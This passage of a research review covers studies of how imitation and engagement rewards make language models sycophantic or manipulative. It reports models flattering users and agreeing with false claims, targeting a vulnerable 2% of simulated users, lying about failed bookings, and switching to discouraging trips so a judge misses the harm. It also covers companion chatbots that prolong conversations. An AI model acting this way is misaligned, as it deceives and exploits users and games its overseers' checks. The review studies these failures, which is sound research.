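The last row is much weaker evidence. On the same assumption, 4% is four claims, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the training had made no difference. One example is still alarming. When the user condemned the claim that people should kidnap and torture someone's relative to force compliance, the original model agreed with the user, but the fine-tuned model called the user's perspective "deeply troubling" and said extreme measures might sometimes be necessary.

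The result for controversial issues may be flat partly because the scoring counts only attempts to persuade the user *towards* the claim. If a model had begun to argue forcefully against a claim, those arguments would not count towards its score.

The results also depend on what counts as an attempt to persuade. Before fine-tuning, the model already "attempted persuasion" on 91% of harmless factual claims, presumably by telling users who doubted a true fact that it was true, so the judge evidently counts ordinary disagreement. In the examples that Chang and colleagues print, the original model tends to acknowledge several points of view, while the fine-tuned model argues for one. When told that fresh juice tastes no better than bottled, the fine-tuned model replies that the fresh taste is "simply unparalleled".

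That is pushier, but it isn't manipulation under the working definition, because an open argument gives people something to reason about. Arguing for a conspiracy theory is worse, since it may leave the user with a false belief. The study measures how readily models try to persuade, not whether they would change anyone's mind. It doesn't count flattery, guilt-tripping or attempts to prolong a conversation, so its results are evidence about persuasion rather than manipulation.

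Chang and colleagues trained only one model with one seed, which is a real weakness because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models were affected in one run but not the other. The study also had no matched control like the one Domingues and colleagues use, where a second copy of the model learns from the same prompts with harmless replies. Here the control could be a copy trained on balanced discussions of the same 56 claims. Without it, some of the change could come from fine-tuning a small model on short essays of any kind.

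For comparison, Chang and colleagues trained another copy on deliberately evil replies written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tried to persuade users of 82% of the plainly harmful claims and 70% of the conspiracy theories, while its support for harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. The copy trained on honest arguments still argued for facts. It became more opinionated and its opinions became less reliable, but it did not start acting against its users.

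### Changing the model's traits from inside

Chang and colleagues also tried to produce persuasion without training. They used trait directions, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that track a trait, and added the ones for evil, sycophancy and hallucination while the models wrote. The models showed the traits as expected, but their attempts to persuade went up slightly on some types of claim and down on others.

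Even a direction built from the benchmark's own examples of persuasion, which should have had the best chance of working, did no better.

So a model can be flattering or nasty without trying to change anyone's mind. This is weak evidence against the idea that a sycophantic character comes with a whole set of manipulative habits. It is weak because adding one direction is a much cruder change than fine-tuning, which adjusts weights throughout the model.

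### Do the arguments work on people?

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used the same Anthropic collection of arguments to test how effectively a trained model persuades. They started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with most of its tendency to refuse removed. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it compliant. They then fine-tuned it on the persuasive arguments, and finally used preference training to favour the arguments that had changed readers' minds most.

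The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or texts from one of the models. The texts covered ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and the models tailored theirs to each reader's background. Participants rated their agreement before and after reading.

| Source of the text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
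| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, plus preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on the arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but statistically clear. Preference training added only 0.03, well within the noise.

This supports the view that imitation can make a model more persuasive as well as more inclined to persuade. But no group read texts from a model trained only on the arguments, so the effect might depend on the earlier conspiracy training. Nor did any group read texts from a model given the same amount of extra training on *unpersuasive* text. Oddly, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and each reader's personal details, although earlier studies had found it persuasive under similar conditions. Dalmiere and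 colleagues also hadn't preregistered their study.

Rewards could still matter despite the preference-training result. The preference pairs came from the same arguments the model had already imitated, so it probably had little left to learn from them. A company that rewarded its model for keeping customers would get new training feedback from every conversation.

The models in this study were also told to persuade, unlike those in Chang's. Neither study tested the same model for both its tendency to persuade and its success at persuading, so it's unknown whether a model that starts persuading unprompted does it well.

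### A model that stopped saying no

Training on persuasion can also make a model easier to persuade. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games between pairs of AI agents. One agent asked for money for a person or group in need. The other had $100 and could give some away, but was told to keep as much as possible. The 15 agents included Qwen3-8B and a copy of it that the researchers had fine-tuned on 8,000 persuasive dialogues.

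The original Qwen3-8B gave away 12.4% of its money on average, while the fine-tuned copy gave away 83.5%. The difference began with the first reply, where the chance of giving anything rose from 14% to 71% after fine-tuning.

The training may have made the copy somewhat better at raising money, but that gain was small next to its loss of resistance. The copy collected 19.8% of the other agents' money, against 9.1% for the original. However, technical failures ended 35 of the original's games on the first turn, about half of those in which it was asking for money, and the researchers scored them as zero. Leaving them out roughly doubles its average to 18%. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the original could ask the fine-tuned copy for money and the copy couldn't ask itself.

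Sadab and colleagues attribute this loss to the dialogues, in which the assistant is always the persuader and so almost never has to turn down a request. This explanation is plausible because SFT trains a model to imitate the examples it is given.

Other explanations are possible, though. When preparing the data, the researchers removed hedging and added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's turns. A model that starts every reply with sympathy may be less likely to end with a refusal. The original model also ran on a commercial service, while the copy ran in compressed form on a local machine. Fine-tuning again on the same dialogues with some refusals mixed in would have tested the first explanation directly.

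If it is right, it applies to chat moderation too. Since Asia couldn't refuse a conversation, logs of work like his would contain few refusals, and a model trained on them might go along with almost anything a customer proposed. This failure is different from manipulation, though a model could easily have both. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss it as well, because they check whether a model complies with forbidden requests, and a request to give to charity isn't forbidden.

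### Teaching refusal, and teaching success

In the same study, Sadab and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 turns from games in which two of xAI's Grok models had kept all their money. The share of its money that Qwen3-4B gave away fell from 94.8% to 1.0%.

This shows that a few hundred demonstrations can teach a small model to hold firm, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach an assistant to let users leave. It doesn't prove that the damaged Qwen3-8B could be repaired, since the researchers only trained a different model to refuse. That model may also have become too firm. It kept everything in 98% of its games, and the game doesn't test whether it would still agree to a reasonable request.

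The researchers used the same method to train another copy of Qwen3-4B to do the asking. The training data was 595 turns by two DeepSeek models, taken only from games in which those models had obtained some money. The average share of the money that the copy obtained from two small models rose from 43.6% to 68.0%. An earlier run against a slightly different pair had shown a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

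Keeping only the successful games seemed to produce a better persuader, and a chat company might filter its logs in the same way. Training on general persuasion dialogues had a much smaller effect. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that filtering caused the difference, but they fit the argument that selecting examples by outcome can matter more than their persuasive style. Both experiments tested persuasion on other models, and people may be harder to persuade.

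### Where does sycophancy enter?

The studies so far added persuasive data to a finished model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) instead followed three open models through their normal training to see when they became sycophantic. The developers of these models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) had released copies from each training stage.

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. If preference training were the main cause, the models should have become much more sycophantic during it. Yang and colleagues checked this with three tests. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has just expressed, where 50% is neutral. The third, on personal advice, is an average of several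 measures, such as whether the model validates the user's feelings and accepts their version of events.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained only | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
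| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 85% of its final score on every test. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

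The 85% figure overstates the effect of SFT because it includes sycophancy that was there before. On the opinion test, OLMo 3 had 77% of its final score after pre-training alone. A fairer measure is the share of the rise after pre-training that had happened by the end of SFT. That share was only 37% for OLMo 3 and 59% for Tülu 3 on the same test. Most of the rest of OLMo 3's rise came from the last stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. On the first test, all three models were worst before SFT, so there was no rise to explain.

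The best evidence for imitation comes from the advice test, where at least 91% of the rise had happened by the end of SFT in all three models. In one part of the test, the SFT models validated the user's feelings in 65% to 84% of their replies, while people answering the same questions did so in 19%. The models had evidently not learned this habit from people like those respondents. Whether it is harmful is a separate question.

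### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues then looked for the examples responsible. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two answers. For each question, they recorded the model's internal activity after the answer that agreed with the user and after the one that didn't. They used the average difference between the two as a trait direction for sycophancy.

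They passed a sample of the training data through the model and gave each example x a score:

s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

Here a(x) is the model's average internal activity over the reply, μ is the average for all the scored training data, and v is the sycophancy direction, scaled to length 1. A positive score means the reply activates the sycophancy direction more than the average training example does.

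Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and preference data scored about equally per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

The examples are less damning than this sounds. One of the top datasets consists of maths problems about named people, including a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report. A model seems unlikely to learn flattery from these problems. Yang and colleagues notice that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun", so the score may partly measure a pleasant tone.

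The direction has other problems as a measure. When the researchers added a lot of it to a model, the model tended to answer "Agree", even when disagreeing would have pleased the user. For Tülu 3, the ranking of the datasets also depended on which version of the model was used to score them. The rankings from the pre-trained and final versions had a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3.

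Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not definitively show causation. A causal test would be to remove the top-scoring datasets, retrain the model and check whether it flatters people less.

Developers can also use trait directions to screen data before training, but they would have the same difficulty telling flattery from a cheerful tone.

### Who wrote the examples?

The claim about paid chat concerns what people write, but little of the text in these experiments is known to come from people. Chang's and Dalmiere's teams both used Anthropic's collection, which comes from a study comparing arguments by people with arguments by Claude, so it presumably contains both. Sadab and colleagues say only that their 8,000 dialogues came from "public persuasion corpora". A well-known set of conversations in which people persuade each other to give to charity has only 1,017 dialogues,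 so most of the 8,000 must have come from elsewhere, possibly from models. Grok generated the demonstrations of refusal, and the evil replies came from Claude.

Much of the SFT data that Yang and colleagues scored also came from models. This weakens their case against preference training as the source of sycophancy, because those models had been through preference training and could have passed on the sycophancy they learned from it. The sycophancy that SmolLM3 seems to have picked up by imitation might therefore come from the rewards used to train the models it imitated.

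Two of the scored datasets are human-written. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, and hired annotators wrote No Robots. Both scored slightly below average for sycophancy in Tülu 3, where the ranking is unreliable, and OpenAssistant did so again in OLMo 3, where the ranking is more stable. This is mild evidence against blaming human demonstrations in general, but it may not apply to engagement-driven ones, because the OpenAssistant volunteers had no reason to keep anyone talking.

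The conspiracy pages in Dalmiere's study may be the closest thing to engagement-driven human writing, since some such sites make money from their readers' attention. But the pages are articles, so they don't include anyone trying to end a conversation.

None of these studies reports training on the words of people whose pay depended on whether someone stayed or came back, and none tested what a model does when a user tries to leave.

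## Is rewarding engagement directly a stronger cause?

A company that wants longer conversations can measure how long people stay and change its chatbot in whatever way increases that time, without needing chat moderators' messages. Developers were already doing this years before ChatGPT.

### XiaoIce and the 23-turn conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in 2014. Its developers aimed to maximise the average number of turns per conversation. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that the longest conversation in China lasted 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, and treats such long conversations as a sign of the chatbot's value to its users.

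Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate this measure. Replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but people who get them tend not to come back. The team therefore averaged the measure over one to six months, so that tricks that drove users away would lower the score. The average still doesn't penalize tricks that prolong conversations without driving users away. The team also worried about addiction, and said XiaoIce might force a break on someone whose very long chat could harm their health.

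In two of Zhou and colleagues' sample conversations, XiaoIce seems to restart the chat after the user starts to end it. One user, exhausted from waiting for a late train, says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and they go on for about 30 more turns. Another user writes "Sweet dreams", and XiaoIce answers "Sleep tight" but then asks if they know that controlling a dream can help them relax. Zhou and colleagues present both conversations as examples of successful empathy.

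This is mild, since the first user admits to not being sleepy either and XiaoIce lets them go in the end. The examples are hand-picked, and it isn't clear that the engagement target produced them. XiaoIce could retrieve replies from a database as well as generate them, so "I am not sleepy yet" may be something a person once typed.

### Bots that made people laugh

Rewarding an emotional response doesn't have to produce manipulation. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put small chatbots online and collected about 45,000 exchanges with users. They then trained new versions on various rewards, one of which counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message. The training was offline, meaning that the bots learned from these saved exchanges and couldn't try new replies on people during training.

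The bots rewarded for laughter became "extremely supportive and cheerful". The researchers measured this by counting phrases such as "you're not alone" and "happy for you".

Their method also penalised the bots for moving away from ordinary language. In simplified form, training maximised:

(average reward) / c − D

Here D measures how far the new bot's replies have moved from the original model's, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, a bot rewarded for asking questions did little else and produced sentences like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the best possible bot gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/c). A reply the original model would never give still has zero probability, but a rare reply with a high enough reward can become common.

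The laughter result is only mildly reassuring, because these bots had little opportunity to manipulate anyone. They had about 77 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The testers were paid workers who had to chat for at least six turns, so they didn't need a reason to stay. Jaques and colleagues also found that replies users upvoted didn't score higher on conversation length, which is a reason to doubt that length measures enjoyment.

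*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more recent live test, which rewarded a model for replies that seemed likely to get a "love" reaction. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and the most heavily optimised version began to end conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps people often react with a heart to a kind goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye early. Rewarding a model for affectionate reactions can teach it very different habits from rewarding it for keeping people talking.

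### How Chai rewarded longer chats

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, rewarded continued conversation much more directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe four steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature. Standard conversational data had made it bland.
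2. They took chatbot replies from the app's logs and labelled each one by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. In another, it counted if the user didn't press the button for a different reply.
3. They trained a smaller model, the reward model, to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it.
4. For each new message from a user, GPT-J wrote several replies, usually four. The app sent the one that the reward model scored highest and discarded the rest.

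This procedure can reward hooks even if nobody demonstrates or wants one. "Good luck tomorrow, sleep well" is usually the last reply in a conversation, so the first labelling rule marks it "not engaging", while a hook that draws one more message is marked "engaging". If the logs contain hooks that work, the reward model will probably learn to score them higher.

Choosing among four replies has a limited effect, though, because GPT-J itself doesn't change. If it writes hooks at 5% of farewells, at least one of four independent attempts will contain a hook about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and even a reward model that always scored hooks highest couldn't raise the rate above that.

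In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Both figures are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. A 30-day experiment compared three labels:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
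| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. This may be because people return when they liked the replies, not when the chatbot prolonged their last conversation. If so, a company that rewards retention has less reason to use hooks than one that rewards conversation length. But Irvine and colleagues didn't measure manipulation, and a chatbot that made people dependent on it would also improve retention.

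Meta has used a more elaborate process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in what they call breadth and 19.4% in depth. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and used these predictions to select replies for supervised fine-tuning. They found such signals noisy, so the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were.

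Some annotators also rewrote poor replies according to guidelines, and their work went into the training sets. This is closer to engagement-driven demonstration than anything documented about Project Omni, although nothing suggests that the annotators' pay depended on engagement.

A company can even pursue retention without training the model. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI improves the system prompt of Ash, its mental health chatbot. In each cycle, Slingshot tests up to three new prompts on real users and adopts the one that most increases next-day retention, if any does. Clinical reviewers see the prompts first, and Slingshot rejects any that do worse on safety or sycophancy tests. These precautions are sensible, but a prompt could pass a sycophancy test and still encourage hooks, because a hook doesn't have to involve flattery.

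### Finding the vulnerable 2%

The engagement studies leave open whether a reward can produce manipulation in a model that starts out well behaved. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this using approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models. The researchers then trained it towards the conversations these users rated best and away from those they rated worst. There were four settings:

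| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drinking | Encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, through a tool that failed out of the user's sight | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | An answer to a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

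In the first experiments, every user gave feedback that the model could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate hard truths, so the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model identified vulnerable users by their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even without this clue, which seems unfairly easy.

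One of the two remedies they tried was mixing standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. It did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them. For example, it might ask whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather. That question sounds like concern, which makes it harder for a judge to catch.

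These experiments show that a reward can create manipulation where there was almost none, but they are less directly relevant to hooks. The users were simulated, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. The model was rewarded for approval rather than engagement. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model had no long conversation to prolong or departing user to stop. Attempts to optimise over as many as ten steps were too unstable to produce more harm.

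### Does every model learn to exploit people?

Later work suggests the outcome depends a lot on the setting and the training method. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models, with half the users vulnerable. They measured how much more harmful each model was towards vulnerable users than towards the others.

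Larger models were less exploitative in therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more exploitative in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. The researchers attribute the difference to details such as whether the model has a therapist's role and whether it has to infer a user's vulnerability from how they write. All the models were small, at 14 billion parameters or fewer, so neither trend may hold for today's assistants.

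The therapy result shows that a model trained on an exploitable reward doesn't necessarily learn to exploit people. The larger models earned high ratings while doing much less harm, and a model could also please these users through its tone or by personalising its replies.

The training method mattered as well. Williams and colleagues selected the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. They conclude that a safe model is protected under this method because it seldom produces the harmful replies that would score well. Training on text the model didn't write, such as a chat moderator's messages, bypasses that protection.

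### Imitating whatever the audience preferred

El and Zou combined imitation with reward. Their models wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Each model then learned to imitate the winning message, so the audience selected the examples and no human wrote them.

The results sound alarming in relative terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, and disinformation in its social media posts by 139%. The absolute rates give a better sense of scale:

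| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |

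Each test used 1,024 items, so Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches to about 15, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. By a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent, only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly too big to be chance, though nine of the ten rates went up, which is also suggestive.

It's also doubtful that the misrepresentation helped Qwen sell. After training, it won 50.08% of sales contests against its original version, which is practically a tie. Llama did improve at selling, winning about 56%, but its misrepresentation barely changed. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results, those figures come from different training methods. With the method in the table, the matching rise in deceptive marketing was 5.7%.

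Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell, so an audience can reward accuracy, or at least not punish it. The results also changed with the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, training still made the messages more popular, but five of the ten rates rose and five fell. Populism and misrepresentation increased for both models with both audiences.

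At least the commercial incentive seems real. The second training method also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. In a test with human participants, sales pitches by a Llama model trained this way beat the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description.

### The GPT-4o update

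OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, among other changes. The update finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before the launch, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and none of the tests required before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model. By that Sunday it could see the problem and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

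OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its fuller account, OpenAI was more cautious about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

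This is good evidence that a well-meaning company can make an assistant worse by giving people more of what they approve of. It is weaker evidence that the reward based on thumbs ratings caused the change, because OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison in which only that reward was removed. The reward also didn't measure engagement, since someone can give a reply a thumbs up and then close the app.

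According to the account, OpenAI also fine-tunes its models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" before any reinforcement learning, so both possible causes were present in GPT-4o's training. The open models that Yang and colleagues studied had already learned much of their flattery by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so a reward may only have to strengthen a habit that began with imitation.

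### Which cause is stronger?

Rewarding a model can take it further from its human examples than imitation does. A model that imitates chats, even filtered ones, only learns the hooks that workers wrote, whereas a model rewarded for its own replies can learn to use a hook at nearly every goodbye and which users it works on. The therapy experiment is the clearest example, since the original model behaved well and nobody showed it how to exploit the vulnerable 2% of users.

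Rewarding engagement can also teach manipulative habits with less bad intent. A developer could innocently copy a moderator's hooks, but someone earlier wanted customers to stay, usually the company that set the targets or wrote the manual. With a reward, there may be nobody who wanted that. The users who liked the new GPT-4o were giving their opinion, and OpenAI wanted to please them.

Imitation has one advantage as a cause: it can introduce a habit that training with a reward would be slow to produce. Eshuijs and colleagues trained each model on about 3,000 of its own replies. Suppose a model writes a hook at one farewell in 10,000. Even if all 3,000 replies were to farewells, it would probably never write a hook, so the reward would have nothing to strengthen. If demonstrations had first raised the rate to 5%, about 150 of the replies would contain hooks. This advantage is smaller at scale,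 because a million farewells on an app would produce about 100 hooks even at the lower rate.

On current evidence, reward is a stronger cause of manipulation in general than imitation is. Experiments have produced manipulation by rewarding approval, whereas the imitation studies mostly show models becoming more likely to attempt persuasion. There is less evidence about hooks in particular. Chai's labels would favour them, but nobody has published a count of hooks before and after training on those labels.

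An experiment could separate the two causes by extending the comparison between retention-paid and flat-wage workers. Researchers would fine-tune one model on each set of conversations, then train a copy of each with a reward for keeping simulated users talking. If demonstrations are the main cause, the model trained on retention-paid chat should use more hooks than the other model even without the reward. If reward is the main cause, both rewarded copies should end up using hooks at about the same high rate. If demonstrations mainly provide habits for the reward to reinforce, the rewarded copy trained on retention-paid chat should reach that rate sooner, and the other should catch up with more training.

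## Do warmth and reciprocity themselves manipulate users?

A warm manner might manipulate people even without hooks, by making them believe things they shouldn't or feel that they owe the chatbot their company. If so, a developer who removed every hook from a set of chat logs would still leave some manipulation in them. This report has so far focused on hooks and mostly treated the friendliness around them as harmless.

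A friendly style is different from agreeing with the user, and both are different from making the user feel obliged to give something back. Suppose a user says they've had a terrible week and are going to stop taking their blood pressure tablets. A friendly assistant might say it's sorry about the week and explain why stopping suddenly can be dangerous. An agreeable one might say that the user knows their own body best. An assistant that makes the user feel obliged might point out that it has listened to them every night this week, and ask them to stay and talk in return.

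All of these could sound equally kind. The friendly reply gives good advice and the agreeable one gives bad advice, but only the appeal to a debt is clearly manipulative under the working definition, because it uses the person's sense of obligation to get more of their time.

### Does a warmer style change what a model says?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can make a model friendlier without changing anything else. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations with people, making the replies warmer but keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies, ranging in size from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

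The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for differences between models and tests, was 7.4 points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points must come from particular models and conditions, since all four test averages are below 10.

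The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and then agrees.

Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible and not fine-tuning in general:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
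- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- The researchers trained "cold" versions of three models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above.
- Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar effect, though a smaller and less consistent one.

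The cold training is the most informative check. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tried it on only two models. The published version adds GPT-4o, but training GPT-4o to be cold required a lower learning rate (a setting for how much each example changes the model) than training it to be warm, so that comparison isn't exact. The published title is also more cautious, replacing "makes them less reliable" with "can reduce accuracy".

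The recipe for warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the models may have been trained on some agreement and not just a friendlier tone. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, which leaves more than 3,600 unchecked. A model that has learned to open with "you're right to feel that way" may easily start telling users that their claims are right too.

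Either way, the warm models were less accurate, but that alone isn't manipulation. A warm model's wrong answer to a trivia question doesn't serve anyone's aim. A company could exploit this weakness by choosing a warm model because agreement keeps customers happy, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the warm models kept users talking.

The finding still matters for paid chat because a developer could filter the hooks out of moderators' messages, train on the affectionate text that remains, and end up with a model more likely to agree with lonely people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that replies from skilled therapists, who can disagree warmly, might teach both warmth and accuracy, so human demonstrations could also help solve the problem. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

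### Softer verdicts for lonely people

Personal questions rarely have a checkable answer, which makes sycophantic agreement harder to identify. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, therefore compared each model's responses to the same posts under two framings. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on each post as the story of an unnamed narrator, then replied to it as if the user had written it.

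One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when the juror was presented as a stranger, but when the user was the juror, it said only that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

Models that had judged the narrator to be in the wrong withheld that judgment from the user in between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. The researchers scored the verdict, not the tone, so a model could be gentle without penalty as long as it still said that the user had done wrong.

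These rates probably overstate the flattery. The prompt about the narrator asked for a comment on their actions, while the user's version contained only the post, so a model may have given no verdict because it wasn't asked for one.

A second comparison avoids that problem because it changed only the information about the user's mood. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash how the user had been feeling raised its rate of sycophancy on these posts by 17 to 25 points. Across the models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often gave evasive answers instead of openly taking the user's side, but evasive answers are also little help to a user who needs to apologise to a friend.

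### Can a computer put someone in its debt?

In his classic paper *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), the sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that nearly every society expects people to help, and not harm, those who have helped them. He argued that it is improper to break off the relationship until the debt is repaid. A person who feels indebted therefore has a reason to stay whether or not they are enjoying themselves.

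Gouldner also thought that the strength of the obligation depends on the giver's motives and on how much they gave up. By that standard, people should owe a chatbot nothing, since it gives up no free time to talk to them and a company sells its attention by subscription.

People don't entirely behave that way, as Youngme Moon showed in *Intimate Exchanges* (2000). In her experiments, a computer interviewed people about themselves. For some participants, it introduced each question with a fact about itself. Before asking about the biggest disappointment of their lives, for instance, it told them that it rarely reached its full potential because most users never needed the speeds it could run at. These participants gave more intimate answers than people who got only the questions, or questions padded to the same length with neutral text.

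The computer never claimed to have feelings, and it's hard to believe anyone thought a short answer would hurt it. Moon argues that people apply social habits to machines without thinking. Alternatively, the computer's remarks may have shown people what sort of answer the interviewer wanted, as a sample answer does on a form. The padded questions rule out length as the explanation, but not this one.

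Moon's experiments make it plausible that an assistant could draw out a user's secrets by confessing to loneliness at night, but they don't show that the confession would keep the user in the conversation longer.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

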